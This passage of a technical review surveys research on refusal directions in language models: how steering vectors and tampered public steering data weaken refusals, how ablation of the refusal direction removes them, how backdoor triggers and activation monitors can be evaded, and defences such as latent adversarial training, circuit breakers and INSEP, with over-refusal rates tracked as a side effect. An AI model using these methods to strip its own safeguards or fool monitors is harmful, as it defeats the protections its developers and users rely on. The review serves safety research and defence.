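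Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, compared with the rate Li and colleagues measured without steering. A 50-point drop means that the attack succeeded on at least half of the requests without steering. On plain requests, the rate typically changed by less than 15 points, but under the templates, steering for some traits raised it by more than 30.

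The effect of steering towards a trait depended much more on the trait's overlap with the refusal direction than on its meaning, which mattered little. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs made attacks less successful, even though that trait sounds dangerous. For each model, Li and colleagues compared each trait's cosine with the refusal direction to the rate at which attack success rose as they increased the steering. With the template that dictates the first sentence, the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, steering changed the success of this attack by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little variation to explain. Each of these fits has only nine points, but the relationship also held for plain requests and for the other template.

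A vector against LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal, and this same overlap made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Some of the apparent gains in safety are therefore just a greater tendency to refuse.

Li and colleagues also found that attack success changed more per unit of cosine in larger models, and concluded that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But how much a vector shifts the refusal component depends on its length as well as its angle. Li and colleagues added the vectors at their original lengths, so longer vectors in the larger models could produce the same trend.

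### Steering against needless refusals

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) used five steering methods to reduce such refusals in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they included examples of those refusals when building the vectors or designed the method to protect them in some other way. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests preceded by 25 jailbreak prompts.

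Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B had a safety score of 0.97 on plain harmful requests and 0.55 on jailbreaks, where 1 is perfectly safe. Steering changed the score on plain requests by +0.01 to −0.10, but lowered the jailbreak score by 0.19 to 0.30. Goyal and Daumé III describe this as a 35–55% drop, relative to the starting score of 0.55. The jailbreak score fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, although in some by less than 0.10.

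The good results on plain requests come partly from the study's design. Goyal and Daumé III chose the strength of each intervention to maximize compliance with harmless requests and minimize compliance with plain harmful ones. The result matters because a developer would probably do the same, and the usual check covers exactly the requests on which the vector was tuned.

They suggest that jailbreak prompts make the activations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones, so a smaller push is enough to make the model comply. This corresponds to the starting value of 3 instead of 4 in the table above. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can't separate a change in how harmful the request appears from the other effects of a long prefix.

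A shrinking margin alone doesn't explain one of their results. A vector trained directly on example answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the harder harmless requests by 21 points, although it was meant to raise it. The vector left refusal of plain harmful requests intact, but the jailbreak score still fell by 0.19. A general shift towards compliance can't explain both changes.

### Removing the overlap

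If the overlap causes the harm, a developer should be able to remove it from the vector before steering:

v′ = v − r rᵀv

This applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of the activations, so it does not remove the model's own refusal signal. The new vector is orthogonal to r and no longer changes the refusal component at the layer where the developer adds it.

Despite the strong correlations, the repair reduced the average change in attack success by only 11–25% in the six models Li and colleagues studied. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers can recreate the change along r.

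The measured direction r may also be only a rough estimate of the direction that matters, in which case overlap with r can predict the harm well even if removing it prevents little of that harm. Suppose steering affects refusal only through a direction t, which has a cosine of 0.45 with r, and the rest of each steering vector is at right angles to both. Every vector's overlap with r is then 0.45 times its overlap with t, so overlap with r predicts the harm perfectly. But removing the component along r reduces the overlap with t by only 0.45², or about 20%.

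One of the methods that Goyal and Daumé III tested already includes a similar repair. It separates needless refusals from justified ones by making the direction for needless refusals orthogonal to the direction for justified ones. The jailbreak score still fell by 0.09 to 0.25.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore searched for a better direction to remove, one that best restores refusals while preserving the vector's intended effect and not making the model refuse more harmless requests. They tested vectors for three traits on plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) they had not used in the search. The table gives average attack success rates.

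| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The intended effect of the repaired vectors averaged 88% of the original in Qwen2.5-14B and over 100% in the other two models. False refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by at most about 4 points.

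In both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often than without any steering, so the method did more than remove a harmful part of the steering vector. Subtracting a component can turn a neutral vector into one that promotes refusal. For example, if refusal lies along (0, 1), the vector (1, 0) has no effect on it, but removing that vector's component along (0.8, −0.6) leaves (0.36, 0.48), which pushes towards refusal. This is why the limits on the search matter. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one vector in the Llama model, false refusals rose by 50 points.

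A developer can also account for safety when building the vector. Xiong and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples for their compliance vector. In Llama-3-8B, attack success fell from 36% to 5% on plain requests and from 93% to 76% under CoP, close to the unsteered rates of 4% and 73%. *OPIUM* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a vector so that harmful prompts produce nearly the same later activations as in the unsteered model, while harmless prompts are still steered. Its safety test used harmful requests without jailbreaks, and Goyal and Daumé III's results suggest that such a test can miss most of the damage.

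### Steering data from strangers

Developers can download other people's steering vectors, and the example texts used to compute them, from public sites such as Hugging Face, and popular software can load them directly. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this creates a supply-chain risk, in which a developer can import a weakness along with somebody else's component.

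Deliberately altering 4–6% of the tokens in sets of example texts produced steering vectors that suppressed refusals while still doing their advertised job, such as making a model answer in Spanish. Across two models and four such purposes, the tampered vectors led to harmful answers to 20–55% of plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, 19–51 percentage points more than the clean vectors.

Ordinary checks gave little protection. Recomputing the vector from the texts confirms only that it matches them, and a language model that screened the altered texts flagged fewer than 2% of them. When tested on harmless requests, the vector usually had its claimed effect.

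Checking each vector's overlap with the refusal direction worked much better. The clean vectors were nearly orthogonal to that direction, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.10, while the tampered ones had cosines between −0.59 and −0.22. Removing the refusal component closed an average of 82% of the gap in attack success between tampered and clean vectors, and it hardly changed the advertised effect. If attacks succeeded 5% of the time with a clean vector and 45% with a tampered one, closing 82% of the gap would lower the tampered vector's rate to about 12%.

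The same repair achieved only 11–25% in the experiments of Li and colleagues. It probably worked better for Aidakhmetov and colleagues because they tampered with the texts specifically to tilt the vector against r, the direction the repair removes. Accidental damage need not align so closely with the researcher's estimate. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tried limiting the overlap while tampering, to get past a developer who screens for it. In the one case they tested, a limit of 0.10 left attack success barely above the clean rate. They did not try tampering aimed at other refusal directions.

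A clean overlap check is therefore useful evidence that a vector hasn't been tampered with in this way, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector is safe. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or its layer changes.

### Do unsteered models fail for the same reason?

Most of these experiments compare the same model with and without steering under the same kinds of attack, so they are good causal evidence that an internal change can shrink the margin a prompt has to overcome. They are much weaker evidence about how prompts defeat an unsteered model. If steering lowers the refusal signal and a jailbreak prompt works through a different mechanism, the two could still combine to produce a harmful answer.

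The restoration experiments of Yu and colleagues make a shared route plausible, as do the repaired vectors in the Qwen models, which made prompt attacks less successful than before. But a general push towards refusal could explain both results.

Steering may do more than move activations along one refusal direction. If that were its only effect, reversing a harmful vector should make the model safer. This mostly happened in the Qwen models, but in Llama-3.1-8B, Li and Kasneci found that AutoDAN's success rose by 30 points with the vectors at strength 1.5 and by 24 points with the same vectors reversed. Part of the damage in the Llama model probably comes from disturbing the computation in general, as Korznikov and colleagues suspected for random directions. A jailbreak prompt need not cause this disturbance.

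A more direct approach is to look for text that has the same effect as a given steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for prompt suffixes that imitate steering vectors in small open models. The suffixes often worked for a vector that makes a model answer in German, but results were highly mixed for a vector that suppresses refusal. The suffixes for that second vector jailbroke models only at modest rates and transferred poorly between models. Some prompts can evidently reproduce part of steering's effect on refusal, and where the search failed, a suitable prompt may still exist.

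## Training models to withstand internal interventions

If internal attacks and adversarial prompts exploit the same weakness, training a model to resist one should also make it more resistant to the other. Developers could then train on internal attacks to harden a model against adversarial prompts with less computation. Finding a single adversarial prompt can take thousands of runs of the model, whereas a few gradient steps can find a harmful change to its activations.

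### Latent adversarial training step by step

Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches a model to behave well while a search algorithm perturbs its activations as harmfully as it can. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed the version that most later studies use for comparison. Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. Let L(y, h) be the loss on the refusal when the request's activations are h, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text. Training then alternates between two problems:

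inner search: find the δ, of length at most ε, that minimises L(ỹ, h + δ)

outer update: change the weights to reduce L(y, h + δ)

Researchers call this a min–max problem because, in its original form, the inner search maximises the same loss that the outer update minimises. Sheshadri and colleagues instead targeted the search at a particular harmful answer. They found that an untargeted search protected about as well as the targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

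One round goes as follows.

1. The model reads the harmful request. The perturbations will go into the residual stream at four layers, spaced roughly evenly through the network (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B).
2. The search moves δ a step in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. If δ has become longer than ε, the algorithm scales it back. With ε = 2, for example, a δ of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (1.2, 1.6). The search repeats this several times, with a separate limit for each layer.
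3. With δ held fixed, the outer update changes the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely despite the perturbation.
4. The model also trains on ordinary conversations without any perturbation, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The next round needs a new search because the worst δ depends on the weights, which have now changed.

The search perturbs only the tokens of the request, since the refusal and the harmful answer are different texts. The deployed model runs without perturbations.

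If the size limit ε is too small, the model can already withstand every perturbation and learns nothing. If it is too large, training prepares the model for states far from anything a request would produce. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the limit by trial. Using a related method, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, found that tripling the strength of the perturbations sharply reduced the success of jailbreaks against a Qwen model, but increasing it further made the model slightly less robust and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

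The table shows how often six kinds of prompt succeeded against the Llama-3-8B chat model in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. AutoPrompt is an older method that uses gradients to search for trigger words.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
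| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Here, protection carried over from the internal perturbations used in training to the prompt attacks used in testing. However, ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR. The hardened model was also trained on perturbed token embeddings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing deeper layers. The researchers tested embedding perturbations separately in Llama 2 7B, and adding perturbations in deeper layers gave the best average robustness. The six attacks were standard and not redesigned to get around LAT, and the researchers still found working jailbreaks by hand.

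The side effects of LAT looked small at first. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The side effects were larger on harder tests of needless refusal. On 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, Coalson and Hong (2026) found in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that LAT lowered Llama-3-8B's compliance from 98% to 60%. On a different set of borderline requests, Chen and colleagues saw needless refusals rise from 10% to 38%.

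Backdoors are a purer test of whether internal training can protect against an unknown input. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues took five such models and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. Ordinary preference training largely failed, and made one of the backdoors stronger. Adding LAT largely removed the harmful behaviour in all five models. With one trigger, the score from a model that rates answers for safety rose from −6.95 before training to −1.27 after ordinary training and 2.78 after training with LAT. Accuracy on MMLU was less than one percentage point lower with LAT than with ordinary training. The perturbations evidently overlapped with the triggers' effects inside the model.

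### Training against one attack, testing with another

LAT searches for a new perturbation for every example. Yu and colleagues, who had found that restoring the refusal component stops several kinds of jailbreak, replaced this search with directional ablation. Every four training steps, their method recomputes the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then removes that direction from the activations on a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. This needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes.

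They tested the trained models with the four prompt attacks from their earlier analysis and with ablation. The table gives the average success rate of the prompt attacks, followed by the success rate of ablation.

| What the model trained against | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.6% / 53.3% | 70.9% / 85.6% | 34.8% / 92.8% |
| Nothing (refusal examples only) | 16.5% / 50.8% | 41.6% / 70.0% | 26.5% / 44.2% |
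| GCG prompts | 12.4% / 43.9% | 27.2% / 44.6% | not tested |
| Embedding perturbations | 9.2% / 36.5% | 27.0% / 67.2% | 12.0% / 64.4% |
| LAT | 9.0% / 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Ablation of the refusal direction | 7.8% / 10.4% | 18.4% / 21.1% | 9.2% / 18.8% |

Training against ablation also protected all three models against adversarial prompts, but training on prompts protected less well against ablation. Training Llama-3-8B on GCG prompts cut ablation's success rate by less than a fifth, and even LAT, which trains against internal perturbations, left it at 45%. A model can therefore withstand small optimised perturbations and still depend heavily on one activation direction, much like the LAT-trained model that resisted a simple text attack but not steering.

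The Gemma results are the clearest sign that robustness isn't a single quantity. Training with embedding perturbations protected Gemma much better against prompts than training with refusal examples did (12.0% versus 26.5%), but worse against ablation (64.4% versus 44.2%). Ranking the two models by an internal test such as ablation would therefore give the wrong order for their robustness to prompts.

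Yu and colleagues argue that the method works because ablation approximates the worst possible perturbation. To test this, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length and found that refusal directions from the last few layers came close to being the most damaging. This is a weak test, because even the most damaging of 99 random directions would be far less damaging than an optimised one.

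The defence had little effect on capability. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, and compliance with borderline harmless requests fell by four points in Mistral and hardly changed in the other two models. The researchers ran the attacks with default settings and did not adapt them to the defence. Some GCG suffixes still worked by leading the model to answer in Italian or in slang. The researchers had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suspect it misses part of what makes the model refuse in other styles.

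### Choosing the layer and the directions to perturb

In both methods, the developer chooses where to intervene and in which direction. Gu and colleagues chose the layers from their own attack results. They collected 4,862 cases in which a random push at a particular layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and used 60% of them for training. They trained the model to give its original safe answer while they applied a new random push of the same size to that layer. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones, giving the new weights the largest share, up to half, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original.

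On the remaining cases, success at the most sensitive layer fell from 36% to 13% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The capability limit probably explains much of the difference, because it allowed the trained weights a share of one half in Qwen but only one tenth in Llama. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by four points in Qwen and three in Llama.

Training at selected layers reduced vulnerability throughout the network, but the most sensitive layer then changed, from layer 14 to layer 19 in the Qwen model. Gu and colleagues call this a "whack-a-mole" problem. An attacker who knows a developer has reinforced one layer can look for the new weak spot. Their tests of the trained models used random perturbations of activations, not targeted ones or jailbreak prompts, and didn't measure needless refusals. They therefore provide little evidence on whether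 this training would help a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

Chen and colleagues think the main problem with earlier methods is that their perturbations are too similar. Aiming for one harmful answer or removing one refusal direction mostly produces direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages. Their method, published in October 2026, has no target answer. It learns 64 directions together, adds each one at layer 10, and measures the average shift it causes at layer 20. These shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximises the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values.

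The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are large and differ from each other. For example, if two directions each cause a shift of length 3, the norm is 3 + 3 = 6 when the shifts are at right angles, but only 3√2, or about 4.2, when they are identical. Averaging over several requests also favours directions with a consistent effect.

The search finds directions that produce harmful answers, even though this objective includes no measure of harm. In one run, the share of harmful answers rose from 17% to about 70% in ten steps. Large shifts at the deeper layer apparently tend to move a harmful request's activations out of the region where the model refuses. The outer update then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under each direction, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model under the same perturbations.

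Chen and colleagues retrained the earlier methods for comparison. The table gives the average score across seven kinds of jailbreak, where lower is safer, followed by the rate of needless refusals.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 / 5.6% | 15.7 / 10.0% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| LAT with a target answer | 10.2 / 21.5% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
| Ablation of the refusal direction | 8.9 / 16.7% | 7.2 / 29.9% | 12.1 / 3.6% |
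| Target-free LAT | 4.1 / 12.5% | 4.2 / 19.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

Much of the improvement was against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code. In Qwen, the earlier methods lowered the attack's score from 23.3 only to about 19 or 20, while the target-free version lowered it to 6.3. This fits the idea that the earlier perturbations were too narrow. But needless refusals about doubled in Qwen and Llama and more than tripled in Mistral, and average accuracy on academic tests fell by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

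Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen to show that the variety of perturbation directions explains the benefit. One version was trained with no perturbation, one with a single targeted direction, one with the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512, and one with all 512. The last two did equally well and clearly better than the others. But going from one direction to 64 increases the number of directions as well as their variety. Training another version on 64 similar directions would have separated the two effects.

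In the same experiment, the versions that kept refusing under all 512 internal perturbations also resisted prompt attacks better, which is some evidence that the two kinds of robustness rise together. This is suggestive at most, because the experiment compared only four versions of one model, and the internal test was built from directions that the best two had trained on. The prompt attacks were standard ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors explores only activations near normal ones, whereas jailbreaks may follow more complicated paths.

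### Rerouting harmful activations

In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation rerouting, better known as circuit breakers, which trains a model without an adversary. Training compares the model's activations on harmful text with those of a frozen copy of the original and penalizes the model when the two point in similar directions. A separate penalty keeps its activations on harmless text close to the original ones. This is meant to leave the model with activations that can't continue a harmful answer, whether a prompt or a direct intervention started it. The model tends to break off or produce nonsense instead.

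Evaluators later bypassed the defence by adapting their attacks to it. This is consistent with Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, where prompts recovered little of the unlearned knowledge from the rerouted model but tampering recovered nearly all of it.

The nonsense that rerouted models produce is also a drawback. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found that a rerouted Mistral-7B gave almost no harmful answers under attack, but only 62% of its responses were well-formed text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the default settings left capability and refusals of harmless requests unchanged, but ablating the refusal direction was as harmful as in the original model. Tuning the settings helped Qwen a great deal, so the default result understates what rerouting can do.

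### Giving refusal more than one support

Suppose a harmful request produces a component of 3 along one refusal direction, r₁, and 2.5 along a perpendicular one, r₂. Suppose also that two models combine these components differently.

| | Refuses when | Normal run | After ablating r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | The two components add up to more than 4 | 5.5 (refuses) | 2.5 (answers) |
| Model B | Either component is above 2 | 3 and 2.5 (refuses) | 0 and 2.5 (refuses) |

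In both models, adding enough of either direction causes a refusal, so a steering experiment would find two refusal directions in each, even though only Model B has a backup if one is ablated. The several directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found therefore don't by themselves make a model safe against ablation.

Coalson and Hong try to build Model B by training. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it from all activations on harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the direction the model has come to rely on and removes that one as well as the first, and so on for ten rounds. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the intervention is

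h′ = h − QQᵀh

The matrix Q is necessary because the directions may overlap. Let r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 2, 1). The components of h along the two directions are 3 and 3.4. Subtracting both removes their overlap twice and gives (−2.04, −0.72, 1), which still has components along both directions. The columns of Q are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so h′ = (0, 0, 1), which has no component along either direction.

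The tests covered five models and six kinds of jailbreak. The average jailbreak success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. With LAT it fell to 2.1%, but the difference between the two methods was too small to be statistically reliable. The advantage over LAT was clearer on harmless requests, where average compliance fell from 95% to 88.5%, compared with 77.6% after LAT. General accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Some individual results were worse. Llama 2 7B complied with only 46% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, down from 72%, and one attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, where LAT had stopped it completely.

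Three of the six attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) searched for prompts against each defended model, so the low rates don't come from reusing prompts that had worked on the original. The searches used their usual objectives. An attacker who knew about the backups might instead reward prompts that reduce activation along all the refusal directions at once, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for one direction.

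The best evidence that backups help against prompt attacks comes from a control version of the training. Each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could still rely on the earlier ones. Like Model A, the control learned several directions that could cause refusal, but ablating all ten in Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate to 97%, compared with 1% for the full method. In Gemma 2 2B, the full method also made prompt attacks about five times less successful than the control did. The two versions differ only in what the training removes, so the added protection probably comes from redundancy inside the model.

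The 1% figure is less impressive by itself because the last rounds of training had taught the model to refuse under nearly the same ablation. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, and jailbreaks weakened these by 10–58% without removing them all. The model still refused after all ten directions were removed, so something outside them must support refusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss.

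Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread out the refusal signal by changing only the training text. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for building directional ablation into a model's weights.) They suspected that typical refusals leave a concentrated, easily found signal because they are short and formulaic. They instead fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 long refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers. Each long refusal contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation.

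| Model | Ordinary model, before and after ablation | Long-refusal model, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The attack was reasonably well informed, since the researchers recomputed the candidate directions for each retrained model at every layer and several token positions, then chose the one that did the most damage while leaving at least 70% of the answers coherent. Removing that direction now also hurt the models' other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about five points in two of the three models, so an attacker gets a less capable model that still mostly refuses.

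The scoring method may overstate the result. A language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and safe answers counted as refusals, so a model that gave the neutral overview and then stopped, or wandered off the subject, would count as refusing. Before any attack, the training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers' four measures did not include needless refusals. They also tested no jailbreak prompts, so it is unclear whether the protection against ablation extends to attacks through the input.

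### Making the refusal direction hard to find

Methods that add backups leave the attacker able to estimate a refusal direction, and to estimate another after the first one fails. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to spoil the estimate. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-of-means direction. If p is an activation's component along the direction, the training reduces

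d = (mean p for harmful − mean p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the harmful and harmless activations have means of 4 and 0 and variances of 1, d is (4 − 0)²/(1 + 1) = 8. Moving the harmful mean to 1 lowers d to 0.5. Halving all the activations would leave d at 8, because the squared difference and the variances would both shrink to a quarter of their size. At each step, an adversary picks the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to tell apart, so the training keeps reducing whatever separation remains. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's normal refusals and answers, so refusal has to depend on something other than the difference in means.

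Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences under five attacks on eight models. Four of the attacks edited the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth was prefilling. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with harm scored from 0 to 1. Heretic is a tool that automatically tunes the weight edit.

| Defence | Harm after ablation | Harm after Heretic | Harm after prefilling | Needless refusals |
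|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 5% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 6% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 5% |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 8% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 5% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 4% |

ART trains models to keep refusing after ablation, Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning, and AMRA moves the refusal signal to random alternative directions. AMRA's low harm scores are misleading because only about half of its answers were coherent. INSEP kept the model's MMLU score at 0.78. LAT almost eliminated the harm from prefilling but reduced the harm from ablation by only a quarter. Yu and colleagues' own results show the same split.

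The poor results of Yu and colleagues' method are harder to explain. In this test it hardly reduced the harm from ablation and made prefilling far more successful, and on five of the eight models it scored lower overall than the undefended model. Coalson and Hong had left it out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. Chen and colleagues' retrained version did resist prompts, so the method's success probably depends on details of the training. Its strong published results against both kinds of attack are promising but not yet well replicated.

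Brugere and colleagues caution against ranking defences by harm alone. On Llama-3.2-1B, LAT had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. They therefore scored each defence by multiplying its safety by the worst of three measures of useful behaviour and by the share of MMLU accuracy the model had kept. INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for rerouting, 0.52 for LAT and 0.47 with no defence. All the defences used their default settings. A search over settings raised rerouting's score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.76, much closer to INSEP's default score on that model but still below it.

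The attackers could recompute the direction on each defended model and choose the best layer, but they didn't know how INSEP works. Brugere and colleagues say they did not test attackers who use gradients to optimise a new direction on the defended model. Such attackers would not need the difference in means that INSEP hides. The attackers' example requests also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The only prompt-based test was prefilling, which INSEP had explicitly trained against. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about weight edits but little evidence about whether hiding the direction stops jailbreaks.

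### Tying harmfulness to refusal

Chua and colleagues started from the opposite end and designed HARC purely against prompts. Since a jailbreak may suppress either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal, HARC trains both to be active together on harmful requests. If p₁ and p₂ are the activations' cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, the loss on a harmful request is

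max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

With a margin m of 0.3, a request with p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.1 has a loss of 0.2, all of it from the weak refusal signal. On harmless requests, a similar loss pushes both signals down. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case a jailbreak hides the harm until the model starts writing.

The two signals become linked during training, as the model changes and the method recomputes the directions. The formula doesn't link them directly, since each term depends on only one of them. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers, and the activations produced by persona and rewriting attacks had moved to where those from plain harmful requests lie.

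HARC reduced the average success of four jailbreak attacks by a factor of 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues report fewer needless refusals than in the original models and about the same general helpfulness. The attackers could adapt their prompts between turns but had no access to the weights.

That restriction matters because HARC may make a model more vulnerable to ablation while strengthening it against prompts. When two unit directions have a cosine of c, ablating one shortens the other to √(1 − c²) of its length. The second direction keeps nearly all of its length at c = 0.1 but only 60% at c = 0.8. Aligning directions thus removes some of the independence that Coalson and Hong's method tries to create. The added vulnerability is only a prediction, because nobody has yet ablated the refusal direction in a HARC model.

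### Correcting activations while the model runs

A developer can also correct the activations during use, without changing the weights. The simplest correction adds a refusal vector to the activations on every request, but this makes the model refuse harmless requests too, and Chen and colleagues criticize two existing methods for this. They describe a third method, which learns from real jailbreaks when to steer, as brittle against jailbreaks it hasn't seen.

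Sparse autoencoders could make the correction more selective by letting a system restore the refusal features only when features that indicate harm are active. Yeo and colleagues' measurements suggest that this would work better in Llama-3.1-8B, where the harm features lost little of their activity during successful jailbreaks, than in Gemma-2-2B. The system would not apply the correction to a request that never activated the harm features, whereas a model trained to have backup refusal mechanisms might still refuse it.

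Run-time correction avoids retraining, though any error in the autoencoder can still affect ordinary answers. It is also easier to remove, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. It can therefore protect a model only if the developer controls how the model runs. Even then, an informed attacker may be able to evade the monitor. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Bailey and others showing that activations can look harmless to a classifier while the model's behaviour stays the same.

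## What attackers and developers have gained from knowledge of a model's internals

Refusal directions gave developers a new target for training, and they gave anyone with a model's weights an easy way to stop it refusing. Many other findings about the inside of neural networks are also useful to both developers and attackers. Attackers who hold the weights have gained the most, because they can change the model directly, while those who can only send inputs have gained much less. Developers' clearest gain so far is being able to spot misuse with little computation.

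### Reading an image classifier's features

The earliest clear examples come from image classifiers. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the features of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They ran a million images through it, took one activation from each, grouped similar activations, and generated a picture of what each group responds to. When they compared the features for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one feature seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label became "great white shark", then "baseball" when they used a larger one.

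The researchers tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 images each. The patches produced the intended wrong label on about two in five images, or about one in two when the researchers also chose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that the adversarial patch wasn't just covering up the original object.

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches found by optimisation, which needs no understanding of the features, work far more reliably than attacks designed by reading the features. But reading the features revealed a confusion that nobody had known to look for, and led to an everyday object that could exploit it. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* presented the method as a way for people both to audit networks and to "attack" them.

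Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described individual neurons with logical formulas built from human-labelled concepts. In a network that classifies scenes, one neuron that contributed to the label "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the label to "grotto", both in this network and in several others trained on the same photographs. Another neuron, which contributed to "clean room", also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the original network's label to "clean room", but this did not happen across the other networks.

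Mu and Andreas suggest that the shared mistake comes from a bias in the training data and that the other mistake comes from a quirk of one network. If an attacker can't look inside the target but can study another network, a mistake caused by the data may carry over to the target, whereas one caused by a quirk probably won't. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes carry over.

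The method also worked on text. In a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, a neuron responded to the word "nobody" and favoured the answer "contradiction". Given a sentence saying that three women were preparing a meal in a kitchen, the network labelled "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" a contradiction, although both sentences could easily be true.

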